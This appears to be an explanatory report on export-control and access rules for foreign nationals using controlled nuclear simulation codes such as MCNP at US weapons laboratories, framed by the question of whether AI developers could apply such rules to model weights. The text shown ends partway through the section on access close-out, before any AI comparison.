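# Foreign nationals and controlled codes at US weapons laboratories, and whether AI developers could use the same rules for model weights

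## The codes, the laboratories and the foreign researchers

Three government laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, design US nuclear weapons and check that the existing ones still work. Much of that work uses computer programs that the government keeps from foreigners. The laboratories also employ and host foreign scientists, some of whom study closely related physics. Several sets of rules keep these scientists from getting the programs. Export law restricts what a laboratory may share with them, and the Department of Energy, which owns the laboratories, reviews their requests for access. Security clearances and separate networks protect classified work. A December 2024 statute also bars citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the three sites, with some exceptions.

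AI developers now have a similar problem. Their most valuable property is model weights, the numbers learned in training that make a model work, and anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Their researchers come from many countries. In June 2026, a US government order cut off foreign nationals' access to two models from Anthropic, a leading developer. Whether AI developers could use the laboratories' rules depends on what those rules protect and from whom.

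### What a simulation code is

A simulation code is a computer program that calculates how a physical system behaves. (Scientists at the laboratories call a program "a code".) The user describes an object's shape and materials, and the program calculates what happens when, for instance, a shock wave or a stream of neutrons passes through it.

One example is MCNP, short for Monte Carlo N-Particle, which Los Alamos develops. It simulates particle transport, the movement of neutrons, photons, electrons and other particles through matter. The program follows one particle at a time, drawing a random number ξ between 0 and 1 to calculate how far it flies before it hits an atom. The distance in centimetres is −ln(ξ)/Σ, where Σ is the average number of collisions the material causes per centimetre of flight. More random numbers determine whether the particle bounces off, is absorbed, or splits the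 nucleus and releases more neutrons. The program averages the results of millions of these particle histories, and the statistical error shrinks with the square root of the number of histories. Engineers can use the results to decide how thick a reactor's shield should be.

Governments restrict some of these programs because a mature code contains knowledge that others can use immediately. It includes the choice of equations, the approximations that make them solvable, and corrections from decades of comparison with experiments. A state that obtained a weapons code would avoid part of that work and perhaps some of the testing. The United States has relied on simulation since it halted explosive nuclear tests in 1992.

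The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also requires the United States to keep nuclear explosive technology from states without nuclear weapons while helping treaty members with peaceful nuclear energy, according to the Department of Energy's *Compliance with U.S. Export Control Laws, Regulations and Policies* (2016), a guide for its contracting officers. A particle transport code is useful for both weapons and energy, which helps explain why the government neither publishes MCNP freely nor keeps it secret.

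### Three kinds of code at one laboratory

Anyone can download some laboratory codes, such as Sandia's LAMMPS, which simulates the motion of atoms and molecules. The Commerce Department's export rules do not cover unclassified software once the public can get it and freely pass it on, as Berkeley Lab, another Energy Department laboratory, explains in its export-control glossary. The Energy Department's contracting guide calls for experts to review material for classified and export-controlled content before it is released, including on the web.

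MCNP belongs to a middle group of codes that are unclassified but export-controlled. It grew out of several special-purpose codes from the 1950s and 1960s, which Los Alamos combined in 1977. In 1983 the laboratory released a version for public distribution through the Radiation Safety Information Computational Center (RSICC) at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, but each new user has to apply for it. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2021), RSICC issues about 1,250 new licences a year, and Los Alamos itself gains about 100 new users.

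RSICC offers one package with the source code, the text that programmers write and can read. RSICC's *MCNP6.3.1* lists another with only executables, which a user can run but cannot easily read or alter. US citizens may request either. Others should generally request the executables to avoid possible delays in approval, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *How To Get The MCNP Code*.

The regulation behind this is 10 CFR Part 810, the Energy Department's rule on assistance to foreign nuclear energy programmes. The Commerce Department licenses most goods and software with both civilian and military uses under separate rules. RSICC says the Energy Department reviews requests for any code in RSICC's collection when they come from foreign persons whose countries are not on a list in the appendix to Part 810. The rule can apply to training as well as to copies of the codes, and Los Alamos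 National Laboratory gives MCNP training for foreign nationals as an example.

The weapons design codes, which simulate how a nuclear weapon works, are classified. They contain Restricted Data, the legal category for secrets about the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons and about related nuclear material. According to the Department's contracting guide, classification is the main protection for the most sensitive technology, and export law is secondary. A user needs a security clearance and a job that requires the code, and cannot get it by submitting a form to Oak Ridge.

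The law separates medical, reactor and weapons codes more neatly than the physics does. The same equations describe neutrons in all three applications, so a specialist in neutron transport could work on any of these codes without changing fields. A laboratory could not restrict the whole subject, so the controls have to apply to particular programs and data.

### The laboratories and their reasons for hosting foreign scientists

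Three of the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, are weapons laboratories. They belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department responsible for nuclear weapons. Los Alamos in New Mexico and Livermore in California design the nuclear explosives, and Sandia, mostly in New Mexico, engineers the other components. Contractors operate all three, so most people who work there are not federal employees. The Department's orders apply to the laboratories through clauses in the operating contracts.

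Most of the other fourteen, including Berkeley Lab and Oak Ridge, belong to the Department's Office of Science and concentrate on fundamental research. They run accelerators, supercomputers and other large instruments, which the Department calls user facilities, and outside researchers apply for time on them. The division of labour is not strict. MCNP, for example, is a Los Alamos code that reaches users through Oak Ridge. Jay Tilden, the Department's director of intelligence and counterintelligence, told a House subcommittee that classified work, unclassified work on sensitive technologies and fundamental research go on alongside one another (*Testimony of Jay Tilden*, 2025).

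One reason the Department gives for letting foreign scientists in is recruitment. Tilden told the subcommittee that the NNSA and Office of Science laboratories rely on a global pool of talent, and that attracting the most skilled scientists is crucial to winning "the race on AI and emerging technologies". He did not say how many posts would otherwise stay empty. Another is that some science is international from the start. The Department of Energy's *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program* (2026), the order that governs foreigners' access to its sites, mentions the Vera C. Rubin Observatory and a large underground neutrino experiment as projects whose member countries share the results by agreement.

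The weapons laboratories have their own reason to admit foreign specialists, which is to talk with them about stopping the spread of weapons. In 2024 the House voted to bar Chinese and Russian citizens from the non-public areas of the Department's security laboratories. The White House objected that the ban would "severely limit" such contacts with Chinese and Russian experts (Ambrose, 2024, *US Lawmakers Aim to Limit Citizens of China and Russia*).

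Critics in Congress answer that the exchange is one-sided. At a hearing in February 2025 (*Senate Hearing 119-45*), Senator Tom Cotton said that one in five foreign scientists in the laboratories was Chinese or Russian and that those countries offered "zero reciprocity". The three witnesses he pressed had no numbers for American scientists at the equivalent Chinese and Russian sites, though one guessed that there were fewer. Geri Richmond, a former under secretary of energy, replied to another senator that "we cannot closet ourselves". The complaint about reciprocity has some force when the question is who gains from the exchange, but it does not settle what foreign scientists can access once inside, which is what matters for the codes.

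### Foreign person and foreign national

Two similar-sounding legal terms determine which rules apply to a scientist. US export law defines a "foreign person" as someone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident (green-card holder) or a protected person such as a refugee. The Energy Department's access order defines a "foreign national" as a person "without U.S. citizenship or nationality", which in practice means anyone who is not a US citizen.

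| Status in the United States | Foreign person (export law)? | Foreign national (access order)? |
|---|---|---|
| US citizen, by birth or naturalisation, with or without a second citizenship | No | No |
| Lawful permanent resident | No | Yes |
| Refugee, or person with asylum | No | Yes |
| Holder of a work, student or visitor visa | Yes | Yes |

Export rules and site-access rules classify permanent residents differently. A physicist with a green card is a US person when a laboratory decides whether sharing source code with her would be an export, but a foreign national when it decides whether she may come on site. The Department's access review therefore applies to her. Berkeley Lab (2026) tells its staff that green-card holders are foreign nationals and that people who have become US citizens are not, wherever they were born.

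Los Alamos National Laboratory's instructions for getting MCNP distinguish only between citizens and non-citizens. But the form for MCNP courses, in the laboratory's *Class Registration*, also includes a question about green cards, because the laboratory uses the answers to check compliance with export law.

Politicians do not always use "foreign nationals" as the Department does. At the 2025 hearing Cotton said that he was concerned about "foreign nationals" and did not mean naturalised citizens or permanent residents. His usage is close to what export law calls foreign persons. Anyone comparing his remarks with the Department's statistics therefore has to check whether each figure includes permanent residents.

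### How many Chinese nationals work in the laboratories

The most recent figures come from a letter that Senators Lee and Cotton sent to the Secretary of Energy on 23 June 2026 to protest against Chinese nationals' access. The full text is in Senator Mike Lee's *Lee, Cotton Sound Alarm on Chinese Thieves in American Labs* (2026). According to the letter, there were about 1,900 short visits by Chinese nationals in fiscal year 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025), about 1,300 long-term research assignments and about 2,100 people in formal employment. Chinese nationals also used the user facilities more than 5,000 times, in person or remotely. The senators attribute the numbers to the Department's own data, but no Department publication containing them has been found, so the letter is the only known source so far.

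The figures cover all 17 laboratories. The senators do not break them down by site, so it is unclear from the letter how many of these people, if any, were at Los Alamos, Livermore or Sandia. The figures also cannot be added up to get the number of individuals, because one scientist may visit twice or use an instrument ten times, and some of the 5,000 uses may be by people already counted as employees or assignees. The senators also do not say whether permanent residents are included.

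Earlier counts are also hard to compare with these. Ambrose reported that the laboratories had granted access to more than 8,000 citizens of China and Russia in fiscal 2023, out of about 40,000 foreign users. For fiscal 2024, The Tribune's *US senators urge ban on Chinese citizens at national labs* (2026) puts the number of Chinese nationals approved to work at the laboratories at about 3,200. The 2023 count combines two countries, the 2024 count excludes permanent residents, and the latest count mixes people with visits, so they can't be used to tell whether access rose or fell.

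The most useful number for assessing the security of controlled codes would be how many of these people can access export-controlled technology. Lee and Cotton did not have that number, and they asked the Secretary for it, among other things.

### Four researchers

Four hypothetical physicists illustrate what each rule does. Each wrote a doctoral thesis on neutron transport and has applied for the same post at Los Alamos. The hiring group maintains an open code, works on the source code of MCNP and advises colleagues who run a classified weapons code. None of the physicists has a security clearance or has ever worked for a foreign government.

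- The Canadian is a native of Canada with no other citizenship, and lives in the United States on a work visa.
- The Chinese visa holder is a native and citizen of China, also on a work visa.
- The Chinese permanent resident has the same birthplace and citizenship, but has held a green card for six years.
- The US-Iranian dual citizen grew up in Iran, where she was born, later became a US citizen by naturalisation and has kept her Iranian citizenship.

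## When letting a foreign colleague see code counts as an export

Before the hiring group shows any of the four physicists its code, it has to consider export law. The United States treats sharing certain technical knowledge with a foreign person inside the country as an export to that person's country, which lawyers call a deemed export. This can apply even if the person never leaves New Mexico.

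The rule is part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. The regulations cover goods, software and know-how with both civilian and military uses. The University of Nevada, Reno's *Deemed exports* says the rule exists because working in a laboratory is an effective way to get sensitive technical information. A researcher who learns how to make something can go home and make it without shipping any parts.

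### What counts as a release

BIS's *Part 734* defines a deemed export as releasing or otherwise transferring "technology" or source code to a foreign person in the United States. "Technology" here means information, such as a design or method, needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item.

A release happens when a foreign person's inspection of something, visual or otherwise, reveals technology or source code, or when people exchange the material in speech or writing. A programmer releases a controlled routine by scrolling through it on a shared screen or emailing the file. Explaining a controlled method over lunch can also count. Berkeley Lab's *Export Classifications* warns staff that lab notes, user manuals and research meetings can all lead to deemed exports.

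The inspection has to reveal something to count as a release. If a visitor passes a monitor but can't make out the text, it would be hard to call that a release. On the same reading, a colleague who has permission to open a folder but never opens it has not inspected the contents. BIS says explicitly that being able to access encrypted files is not a release if the encryption meets set standards and nobody else holds the means of decryption. Under a separate provision, anyone who hands over a password or key, knowing that it will release controlled material, needs the same authorisation as for handing over the material itself.

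RSICC, the Oak Ridge centre that distributes MCNP, is stricter than the Commerce definition seems to require. It makes each licensed user responsible for preventing access by anyone else, including IT staff, because such access may be a violation. A system administrator who could access a copy needs a licence for that exact version, even if he never runs it. This approach is easier to enforce, because a laboratory can check who has permission to open a file more easily than it can prove that nobody looked at it.

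### Source code and object code

A compiler turns source code into object code, the instructions a machine carries out. An executable is object code that is ready to run. The deemed-export definition covers source code "but not object code", so under the Commerce rules a foreign colleague in the United States may generally have a program's executable even if sharing its source code would require a licence.

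BIS doesn't explain the distinction between source code and executables in the regulation. The most likely reason is that the rule is meant to stop knowledge from passing to a person. Source code shows which equations the developers chose, how they approximated them and what corrections they added later. A reader can change these or copy them into another program, whereas the executable produces the answers without showing the method.

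The exemption applies only to releases inside the country. If the colleague emails the executable to Beijing or takes it there on a laptop, that is an ordinary export, because the general definition covers sending any item abroad. The exemption also does not cover conversation, so a developer who hands over the executable and then explains the controlled algorithm inside it may have released technology.

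Export is defined separately for encryption software, as sending it out of the country or giving it to a foreign country's embassy or affiliate in the United States. Showing encryption source code to a foreign colleague in the next office therefore isn't an export. So regulators chose to protect source code this way for some kinds of software and not for others.

### Which citizenship counts

BIS treats releasing source code to a foreign national as an export to the person's "most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency", regardless of birthplace. Releasing code to someone born in Iran who later became a Canadian citizen is therefore an export to Canada.

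The earlier wording, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), described a deemed export as going to the foreign national's "home country or countries", which left unclear how to treat someone with two passports. BIS (2016) replaced that text when it rewrote the EAR's main definitions. Some guidance still refers to more than one country, but the regulation prevails where they differ. BIS's *Deemed Exports*, a web page for applicants, mentions the person's "country or countries of nationality", and the Energy Department's contracting guide still has the pre-2016 phrase.

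None of this matters for the permanent resident or for the dual citizen, even with her Iranian citizenship, because neither is a foreign person.

### Published code and fundamental research

Two exclusions keep most university science, and much of what the laboratories do, outside the EAR.

One exclusion covers published material that anyone may pass on, such as LAMMPS. MCNP would not qualify, despite its thousands of users, because each of them signs a licence that forbids redistribution, as Valentine explains in *Radiation Safety Information Computational Center (RSICC)* (2023). The exclusion also applies before publication, so a scientist may send a manuscript or an algorithm to foreign co-authors, editors and reviewers if the intention is to make it public on acceptance.

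The other exclusion is for fundamental research, which is research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared widely. Technology or software that arises from such research is outside the EAR if the researchers intend to publish it and are free to do so. The exclusion does not cover controlled material used in the research. Suppose the hiring group is developing a faster way to sample particle collisions and plans to publish a paper about it. The Chinese visa holder may help devise the method and read all the results. If testing the method means reading the source of a controlled code, he needs authorisation for that source, because the research uses the code but did not produce it.

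Researchers can also lose the exclusion by agreeing to certain restrictions. Berkeley Lab's *Export Control Overview* warns that research comes under export control if they sign a non-disclosure agreement, let a sponsor decide which results may be published, or accept a sponsor's limits on the team's citizenship. A sponsor who insists on a citizens-only team, perhaps out of caution, can therefore turn an open project into a controlled one. Routine review of papers does not remove the exclusion, because BIS accepts the systems that federally funded research centres, including the weapons laboratories, use to check what their scientists release.

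The Energy Department also has its own policy, stated in its contracting guide, of opposing interaction with terrorist and embargoed countries, even over openly publishable literature, unless specific government policy supports it.

### From classification to licence

If neither exclusion applies, the laboratory has to work out whether it needs a licence. It first establishes which agency has jurisdiction over the code, then finds the matching entry on that agency's control list. Berkeley Lab prefers to ask the manufacturer for the classification of a commercial product. For its own software, the scientist who knows the program classifies it with the export compliance office. Entries on the Commerce Control List give the reason for control, such as national security or nuclear nonproliferation. Software that is subject to the EAR but not on the list is called EAR99, and most releases of it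 need no licence.

The laboratory next establishes whether the colleague is a foreign person and, if so, which country counts as the export's destination. A chart published by BIS shows which reasons for control require a licence for each country, so the same source code may need a licence for China but not for Canada. The laboratory also has to screen names. Berkeley Lab uses commercial software to check people and institutions against government lists of restricted parties, and it looks more closely at any export to a Chinese university.

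An exception may still remove the licence requirement. One, called Technology and Software under Restriction, allows some material controlled for national security reasons to go to a group of mostly friendly countries. The recipient must first give a written assurance not to pass the material on to certain other destinations. The exception does not cover Chinese citizens, because China is not in the group.

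Otherwise the employer applies to BIS. The application describes the foreign colleague's background and immigration status, the project and the exact technology he would see. BIS consults the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, which can object. A 1995 executive order gives the government 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, but time spent waiting for the applicant's answers doesn't count, so a scientist may wait longer. Requests for MCNP go through a different channel, and Los Alamos National Laboratory tells students that properly prepared ones typically take two weeks.

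BIS can refuse a licence application, approve it, or approve it with conditions. A deemed-export licence typically covers a named person and a defined body of technology, so if the colleague moves to another project, the laboratory may have to apply again. The laboratory also has to show, in a technology control plan, how it will keep the colleague away from everything the licence doesn't cover. The plan normally includes locks and badges, computer access, staff screening, training and internal checks.

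RSICC's conditions for shared computers show what such a plan might involve when the protected item is a program. File permissions must allow only licensed people to open it, and RSICC recommends multi-factor authentication. Some users are licensed only for the executable, so RSICC advises administrators to delete the source code after installation. One person is responsible for each cluster and sends RSICC a list of its users by 30 November each year. For export-controlled documents, the Department's contracting guide recommends a label that limits access to US persons unless the programme manager approves someone else.

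### Arms rules and nuclear rules

The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover military items and related technical data, also apply at weapons laboratories. The laboratories encounter them mainly in work for other agencies, such as the Department of Defense. Under ITAR, a release to a foreign person is an export to every country where that person holds or has ever held citizenship or permanent residency, according to JD Supra's *Hot Topics in International Trade*. The Iranian-born Canadian, who counts only as Canadian under the EAR, would also count as Iranian under ITAR.

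For particle transport codes, the Energy Department's Part 810 matters most. It mainly covers technology for producing special nuclear material (plutonium and enriched uranium). According to RSICC, every version of MCNP falls under Part 810, including executables. The EAR do not apply to items that the Energy Department controls exclusively under Part 810, so the Commerce exemption for object code does not cover MCNP.

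The Department of Energy (2015) described that year's revision of Part 810 as its first comprehensive update since 1986. The revised rule generally authorises most peaceful nuclear assistance to countries listed in its Appendix A, so nobody has to apply. Assistance to other countries needs a specific authorisation from the Secretary of Energy. Canada appears in eCFR's *Appendix A to Part 810—Generally Authorized Destinations*, but China, India and Iran do not. Some activities, including enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel, need the Secretary's approval for any country. A Canadian who wanted MCNP for enrichment work would therefore need that approval even though Canada is on the list.

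Like the EAR, Part 810 does not cover public information, the results of fundamental research or transfers to permanent residents, according to the Department of Energy's *Part 810 Frequently Asked Questions*. But it treats foreign staff differently. A citizen of an unlisted country who works at a site licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, such as a commercial power station, can get nuclear technology under a general authorisation. The conditions, which FindLaw reproduces, include lawful employment by a US employer and a confidentiality agreement. The Code of Federal Regulations (2022) also requires the employer to notify the Department. The weapons laboratories are not licensed by the Commission in this way, so a Chinese engineer may get access to controlled reactor technology more easily at a power station than at Los Alamos.

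The export rules that apply to a program can also change. RSICC reports that the Department asserted control over SCALE, another widely used nuclear package, in February 2023. All versions now fall under Part 810, including copies users already had.

### The contractor's responsibility

Contractors operate the laboratories, so it matters who is responsible for a mistake. In October 2015 the Department of Energy issued a rule that added export clauses to its contracts. *Contract clause*, an entry in the Department's acquisition regulations, requires contracting officers to include the version for laboratory operators in every solicitation and contract for running a laboratory.

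*Compliance with export control laws and regulations (Export Clause)* (2015) requires the contractor to comply with all applicable export laws, regardless of the information in the clause. A contractor therefore can't excuse a violation by arguing that the Department failed to mention a particular regulation. The contractor must also include the clause in subcontracts, so it applies to a software firm that maintains one module of a code.

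The clause neither adds to export law nor waives any of it, but it makes a contractor's violation of export law a breach of contract as well. It repeats a national policy that the products of fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible, but states that the policy does not override any statute. A controlled code stays controlled even when scientists use it in open research.

In practice the contractor makes most of the decisions. Its specialists classify the code and review foreign visitors' requests to prevent accidental transfers of controlled technology, and its compliance office applies for licences. The Department's contracting guide calls transfers to foreign visitors and assignees the most critical issue in any visit, and requires the contractor to report violations. This keeps the decisions close to the people who understand the software, but those people also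 want the new colleague to start work.

### The four physicists ask for a code

Suppose the hiring group has two unclassified transport codes. One is under Commerce jurisdiction, and its control-list entry requires a licence for China but not for Canada. The other is MCNP. Each physicist asks for the source code and, if that proves difficult, for the executable alone. All of them will use the codes in Los Alamos for reactor shielding.

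| Physicist | Commerce code: source | Commerce code: executable | MCNP: source | MCNP: executable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian, work visa | Deemed export to Canada, no licence needed | No deemed export | General authorisation, but RSICC would need NNSA approval | General authorisation |
| Chinese, work visa | Licence from BIS | No deemed export | Specific authorisation | Specific authorisation |
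| Chinese, permanent resident | No deemed export | No deemed export | No authorisation needed | No authorisation needed |
| US-Iranian dual citizen | No deemed export | No deemed export | No authorisation needed | No authorisation needed |

For the Commerce code, only the Chinese visa holder needs a licence, and only for the source code. He can start using the executable at once, as long as it stays in the country and his colleagues don't explain controlled details of how it works. For MCNP, using only the executable would not help him, because Part 810 does not distinguish between source code and executables.

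The Canadian's position depends partly on where he gets MCNP. His country is on the list, but RSICC needs NNSA approval before it gives the source code to anyone who is not a US person. Los Alamos staff get the program from the laboratory, so the laboratory has to make the check. Under the Department's contracting guide, headquarters programme offices are to consult the NNSA's nonproliferation office before they share nuclear codes with foreign participants.

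Export law lets the permanent resident and the dual citizen read everything in the table, but RSICC's paperwork is less clear. Its June 2016 form, the *Software Export Control Agreement*, prohibits distribution to any citizen of Iran, with no exception for someone who is also American. RSICC's conditions for shared computers require special approval for anyone whose citizenships include an unlisted country. Read literally, that requirement covers both people, although neither is a foreign person under export law. A cautious administrator who follows the form could refuse access to someone whom the regulation permits to have it. The Department's separate review of access to its sites may also delay the permanent resident, whom it counts as a foreign national.

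The MCNP package from RSICC comes with a user manual, utility programs and a large set of test problems, and users can also get the nuclear data libraries. With these and the executable, the Chinese physicist could calculate how thick a shield must be, or whether a given arrangement of uranium would sustain a chain reaction, and could rerun the program with new inputs as often as he liked. He would not see the developers' comments or be able to alter the physics easily. A skilled programmer can translate an executable back into something readable, but the result usually lacks the original names and explanations, and making sense of a program this size would take a long time.

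Someone who has only the executable can therefore get the program's results without seeing its method. Withholding the source code might be enough protection for a company worried about a rival copying its software. It is less effective against a state that mainly wants correct answers about nuclear materials, which may be why Part 810 controls the executable as well as the source code.

RSICC has a third option for people like the Chinese visa holder. In limited cases, it lets citizens of unlisted countries run MCNP on a secure server at Oak Ridge. The server holds only executables and blocks users who try to upload disallowed types of files, Valentine told FedScoop. Users get the output of their calculations but never have a copy of the program. Those with only cloud access may not use RSICC's software on any other cluster. In fiscal years 2021 to 2023, cloud access cost $1,746, compared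 with $950 for a request that needed only general approval.

### Nationality as the test

The main objection to the deemed-export rule is that it depends on a person's legal status and not on anything the person has done. The two Chinese physicists differ only in their immigration status, yet only one has to wait for a licence to read the Commerce code's source. The rule can delay a visa holder who left China as a small child and has no ties there, but it never applies to a permanent resident who reports to a foreign intelligence service.

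In 2004 the Commerce Department's inspector general recommended counting a person's country of birth, which would have brought many more people under the rule. Universities and companies objected, and in 2006 BIS dropped the idea. It kept using a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, reasoning that the country someone has most recently chosen to join better indicates their present ties.

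The Department then appointed the Deemed Export Advisory Committee, chaired by Norman Augustine, a former head of the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. The committee reported in December 2007 that the rule no longer served its purpose well. It wanted the government to control fewer technologies and guard those more carefully. It also recommended assessing each person's loyalties more fully, including by considering their birthplace, earlier countries of residence, and past and present activities. Under its proposals, organisations with good internal safeguards could have qualified as "trusted" and needed to apply for fewer licences.

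Little of this made it into the regulation. BIS set up a standing committee of outside experts on emerging technology and research, and asked the public for views on broader criteria. But when it rewrote the definitions in 2016, it kept the test based on a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, which still applies as of August 2026.

BIS does consider an employee's ties to other countries elsewhere in Part 734, in a provision for employers outside the United States. A German company with lawful access to American technology may, under certain conditions, share it with an employee from a third country. One way to qualify is to screen the employee for "substantive contacts" with countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Such contacts include regular travel to those countries, business relationships, a home there or a salary from there. The company must keep its screening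 records for at least five years and show them to BIS on request. The provision states that nationality does not in itself prohibit access. It is hard to see why the rules let a German company make this assessment but not a laboratory in New Mexico.

Still, the test would help fewer people than its supporters might hope. Substantive contacts also include recent or continuing contact with nationals of the embargoed countries. A Chinese physicist who phones her parents every week and visits them each summer would probably have such contacts, and BIS presumes that an employee with them is a diversion risk. The test would help those who have cut their links with home. Employers would also have to ask about family, travel and money, which is far more intrusive than looking at a passport.

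The best argument for the present rule is that citizenship determines only whether a licence application is required. Officials then consider the individual, the project and the technology, and they can approve the release with conditions. Citizenship is also easy for an employer to check, using a passport on the first day of work. This is a reasonable answer to the visa holder's complaint, but it doesn't address his delay. The rule also does nothing about a permanent resident or citizen with dangerous ties, because no official reviews their case when nobody has to apply for a licence on their behalf.

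## How a foreign national's request for unclassified access is decided

The Department of Energy's Order 142.3C, approved on 31 March 2026, applies to anyone without US citizenship who wants to enter the department's sites or use its information or technology for unclassified work. The department therefore reviews permanent residents, even though export law's restrictions on foreign nationals don't cover them. Access approval is separate from an export licence, and a physicist may need both for the same code.

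Order 142.3C covers both visits and remote access, however brief. Even a two-hour interview on site requires a review, according to the Department of Energy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, written for the previous version of the order. 142.3C replaced that version in the contract for Fermilab, a physics laboratory near Chicago, on 2 April 2026, according to the contract's list of orders, *FFDG Prime Contract Appendix I Section J9*.

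### Which country counts

The strictness of the review depends largely on the applicant's country. The Department keeps a Sensitive and Other Designated Countries List with three groups: state sponsors of terrorism (designated by the State Department), countries of risk, and "other designated countries". The list is internal, and Berkeley Lab shows it only to people with a laboratory email address. But Jefferson Lab (2025), a physics laboratory in Virginia, told its staff that the two strictest groups contained Cuba, North Korea, Iran, Syria, Belarus, Russia and China (including Hong Kong and Macau). In February 2022 the countries of risk were only China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, so Belarus is probably a later addition.

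People count as nationals of a country of risk if they were born there, are citizens of it, or work for or represent an organisation based there. If a person has such ties to several countries, the laboratory follows the rules for the most restricted one. In the Department of Energy's example, the laboratory must treat someone from a non-sensitive country as a national of a country of risk if they do work for a university there.

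The Iranian-born Canadian, who counts only as Canadian under Commerce's export rules, therefore counts as Iranian when he asks for site access.

### What goes into a request

Suppose Los Alamos wants to hire the Canadian. The laboratory has to state in its request what information or technology he would use, which areas he would enter, why he needs access and which Department programme would benefit. It also gives start and end dates.

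The laboratory must also state whether the work involves a sensitive subject. A sensitive subject is an unclassified topic that is controlled by export law, restricted in the Department's Science and Technology Risk Matrix, or part of one of a few categories of protected information, such as weaknesses in computer systems. MCNP is a sensitive subject because Part 810 controls it. Berkeley Lab's *Sensitive Subjects* warns staff that what counts as sensitive can change.

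The Canadian submits a CV listing his degrees, his scientific specialities and every job since he was 18, with no gaps in the last ten years. Like every applicant, he also provides contact details, passport numbers and any other names or citizenships he has had. He signs a statement that his CV and immigration information are complete and accurate, and he can be prosecuted for false statements.

Applicants with ties to a country of risk or a state sponsor of terrorism complete a longer questionnaire instead. It covers ten years of work, all education, and contact details for the current supervisor and any recent doctoral adviser. They list their publications with all co-authors, their patents and the journals for which they have reviewed papers. They must also disclose:

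- money from the government of a country of risk in the last seven years, including through talent programmes, which governments use to recruit scientists
- any service in such a country's military, intelligence or security services
- immediate family members who work for such a government, as far as the applicant knows

The laboratory enters all this in the Foreign Access Central Tracking System (FACTS), the Department's database of requests. Only US citizens may use FACTS.

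### The reviews and the indices check

Each laboratory has a site security plan, which a federal security official approves. The plan must provide for an export-control review, which includes checking whether the work needs a licence, and for coordination with counterintelligence officers, who try to detect and prevent foreign spying. It also sets out when specialists in fields such as technology transfer review a request.

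Counterintelligence officers compare requests with a list of organisations that the Department considers an intelligence risk. They must advise the laboratory on every applicant from a country of risk before it grants access. They also arrange the indices check, in which the Department asks other government agencies whether they have information about the applicant.

Applicants from countries of risk and state sponsors of terrorism, and most applicants from other countries on the sensitive list, cannot start until the check is complete. For everyone else, the requirement depends on the subject and the place. The Canadian would need no check if he worked only on the open code in a property protection area, a zone with controlled entry that mainly protects the Department's property. But he would also work on MCNP, a sensitive subject, so he needs a check. At a site with no classified work,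 he could start before the results arrived, but Los Alamos has classified work, so he has to wait.

The Department recommends that laboratories submit a request at least 45 days before the start date, but the order sets no deadline for the agencies that do the checking. In December 2025 Jefferson Lab told staff that the vetting period for people from the two strictest groups had increased from seven days to 45. Berkeley Lab asks for 60 days' notice for anyone from a country on the sensitive list, and reports that reviews take almost that long. It processes requests for other foreign nationals in about 21 days.

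In exceptional or urgent cases, a counterintelligence consultation can replace the completed check if the head of the Department's field office and the senior counterintelligence officer agree. The order does not allow this for employment, so none of the four physicists could use it to start work sooner.

An indices check is valid for two years. If an approval lasts longer, FACTS automatically requests a new check before the old one expires. An approval can last at most two years if it involves a national of a country on the sensitive list, a sensitive subject, or an area with tighter security than a property protection area. Other approvals can last up to four years. No approval can outlast the person's lawful immigration status.

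### The Risk Matrix and the enhanced review

The Science and Technology Risk Matrix applies to emerging research that the Department wants to protect but that classification and export law do not cover. It mainly addresses economic and intellectual competition. The Department calls the restricted entries "red", but the order does not list them.

If someone from a country of risk requests access to a red area, the request needs an enhanced review:

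1. The laboratory and the head of the Department's field office establish that the work is in a red area. The field office must agree to proceed, or the request ends there.
2. The request must include a written explanation of how the access would benefit the United States.
3. The Department's intelligence office carries out a deeper background check with other intelligence agencies, using the questionnaire.
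4. Two levels of headquarters management review the request, and an under secretary or someone the under secretary designates makes the decision.

The Department can also approve whole categories of such requests at once, for example under an agreement with another government.

The matrix is for subjects that the government has not already decided how to control, so it is not meant to duplicate export controls. An export-controlled code such as MCNP is a sensitive subject, but that alone should not put it in a red area. A Chinese physicist who wants to read MCNP's source code might therefore need only the laboratory's approval under this order, plus the Part 810 authorisation, while a request to work on some uncontrolled new technology could go to an under secretary. An enhanced review under this order doesn't necessarily mean that the technology is more dangerous.

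### Who approves access and who settles disagreements

Only US citizens can approve access. For most requests, the head of the field office has this authority and can delegate it to the laboratory director. The director can pass it to another US citizen employee, who cannot delegate it further. If the director is not a citizen, the field office must choose someone else.

Nationals of state sponsors of terrorism who do not have a green card need approval from the Secretary of Energy or one of a few senior officials authorized by the Secretary. The laboratory can approve later extensions itself. Those with a green card need only the same approval as other applicants. Berkeley Lab states the rule more strictly, telling staff that people from these countries remain barred from its sites unless they meet certain exemption criteria.

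Under the order, counterintelligence officers serve as advisers. If the laboratory disagrees with them about the risk, the head of the field office decides in coordination with them and sets any conditions. If the head of the field office disagrees with the officers, the decision goes to the headquarters official responsible for the laboratory, who coordinates with the Department's director of intelligence and counterintelligence. If that official and the director disagree, an under secretary makes the final decision.

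At every level, then, the decision is made by a manager who is responsible for the laboratory's work as well as its security. This makes it less likely that security staff will block useful research over a small risk. It also lets managers overrule a warning, though they may not do so often. At Berkeley Lab, the local counterintelligence office does a final review and gives "formal sign-off", which sounds more like a veto than advice. A laboratory would take a case to headquarters only if it badly wanted that particular scientist.

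### New information and close-out

Foreign nationals must report a change of employment to the laboratory within 30 days. Suppose the Canadian, a year into his post, accepts a paid position at a university in Beijing. He would then count as a national of a country of risk, because he works for an institution in one.

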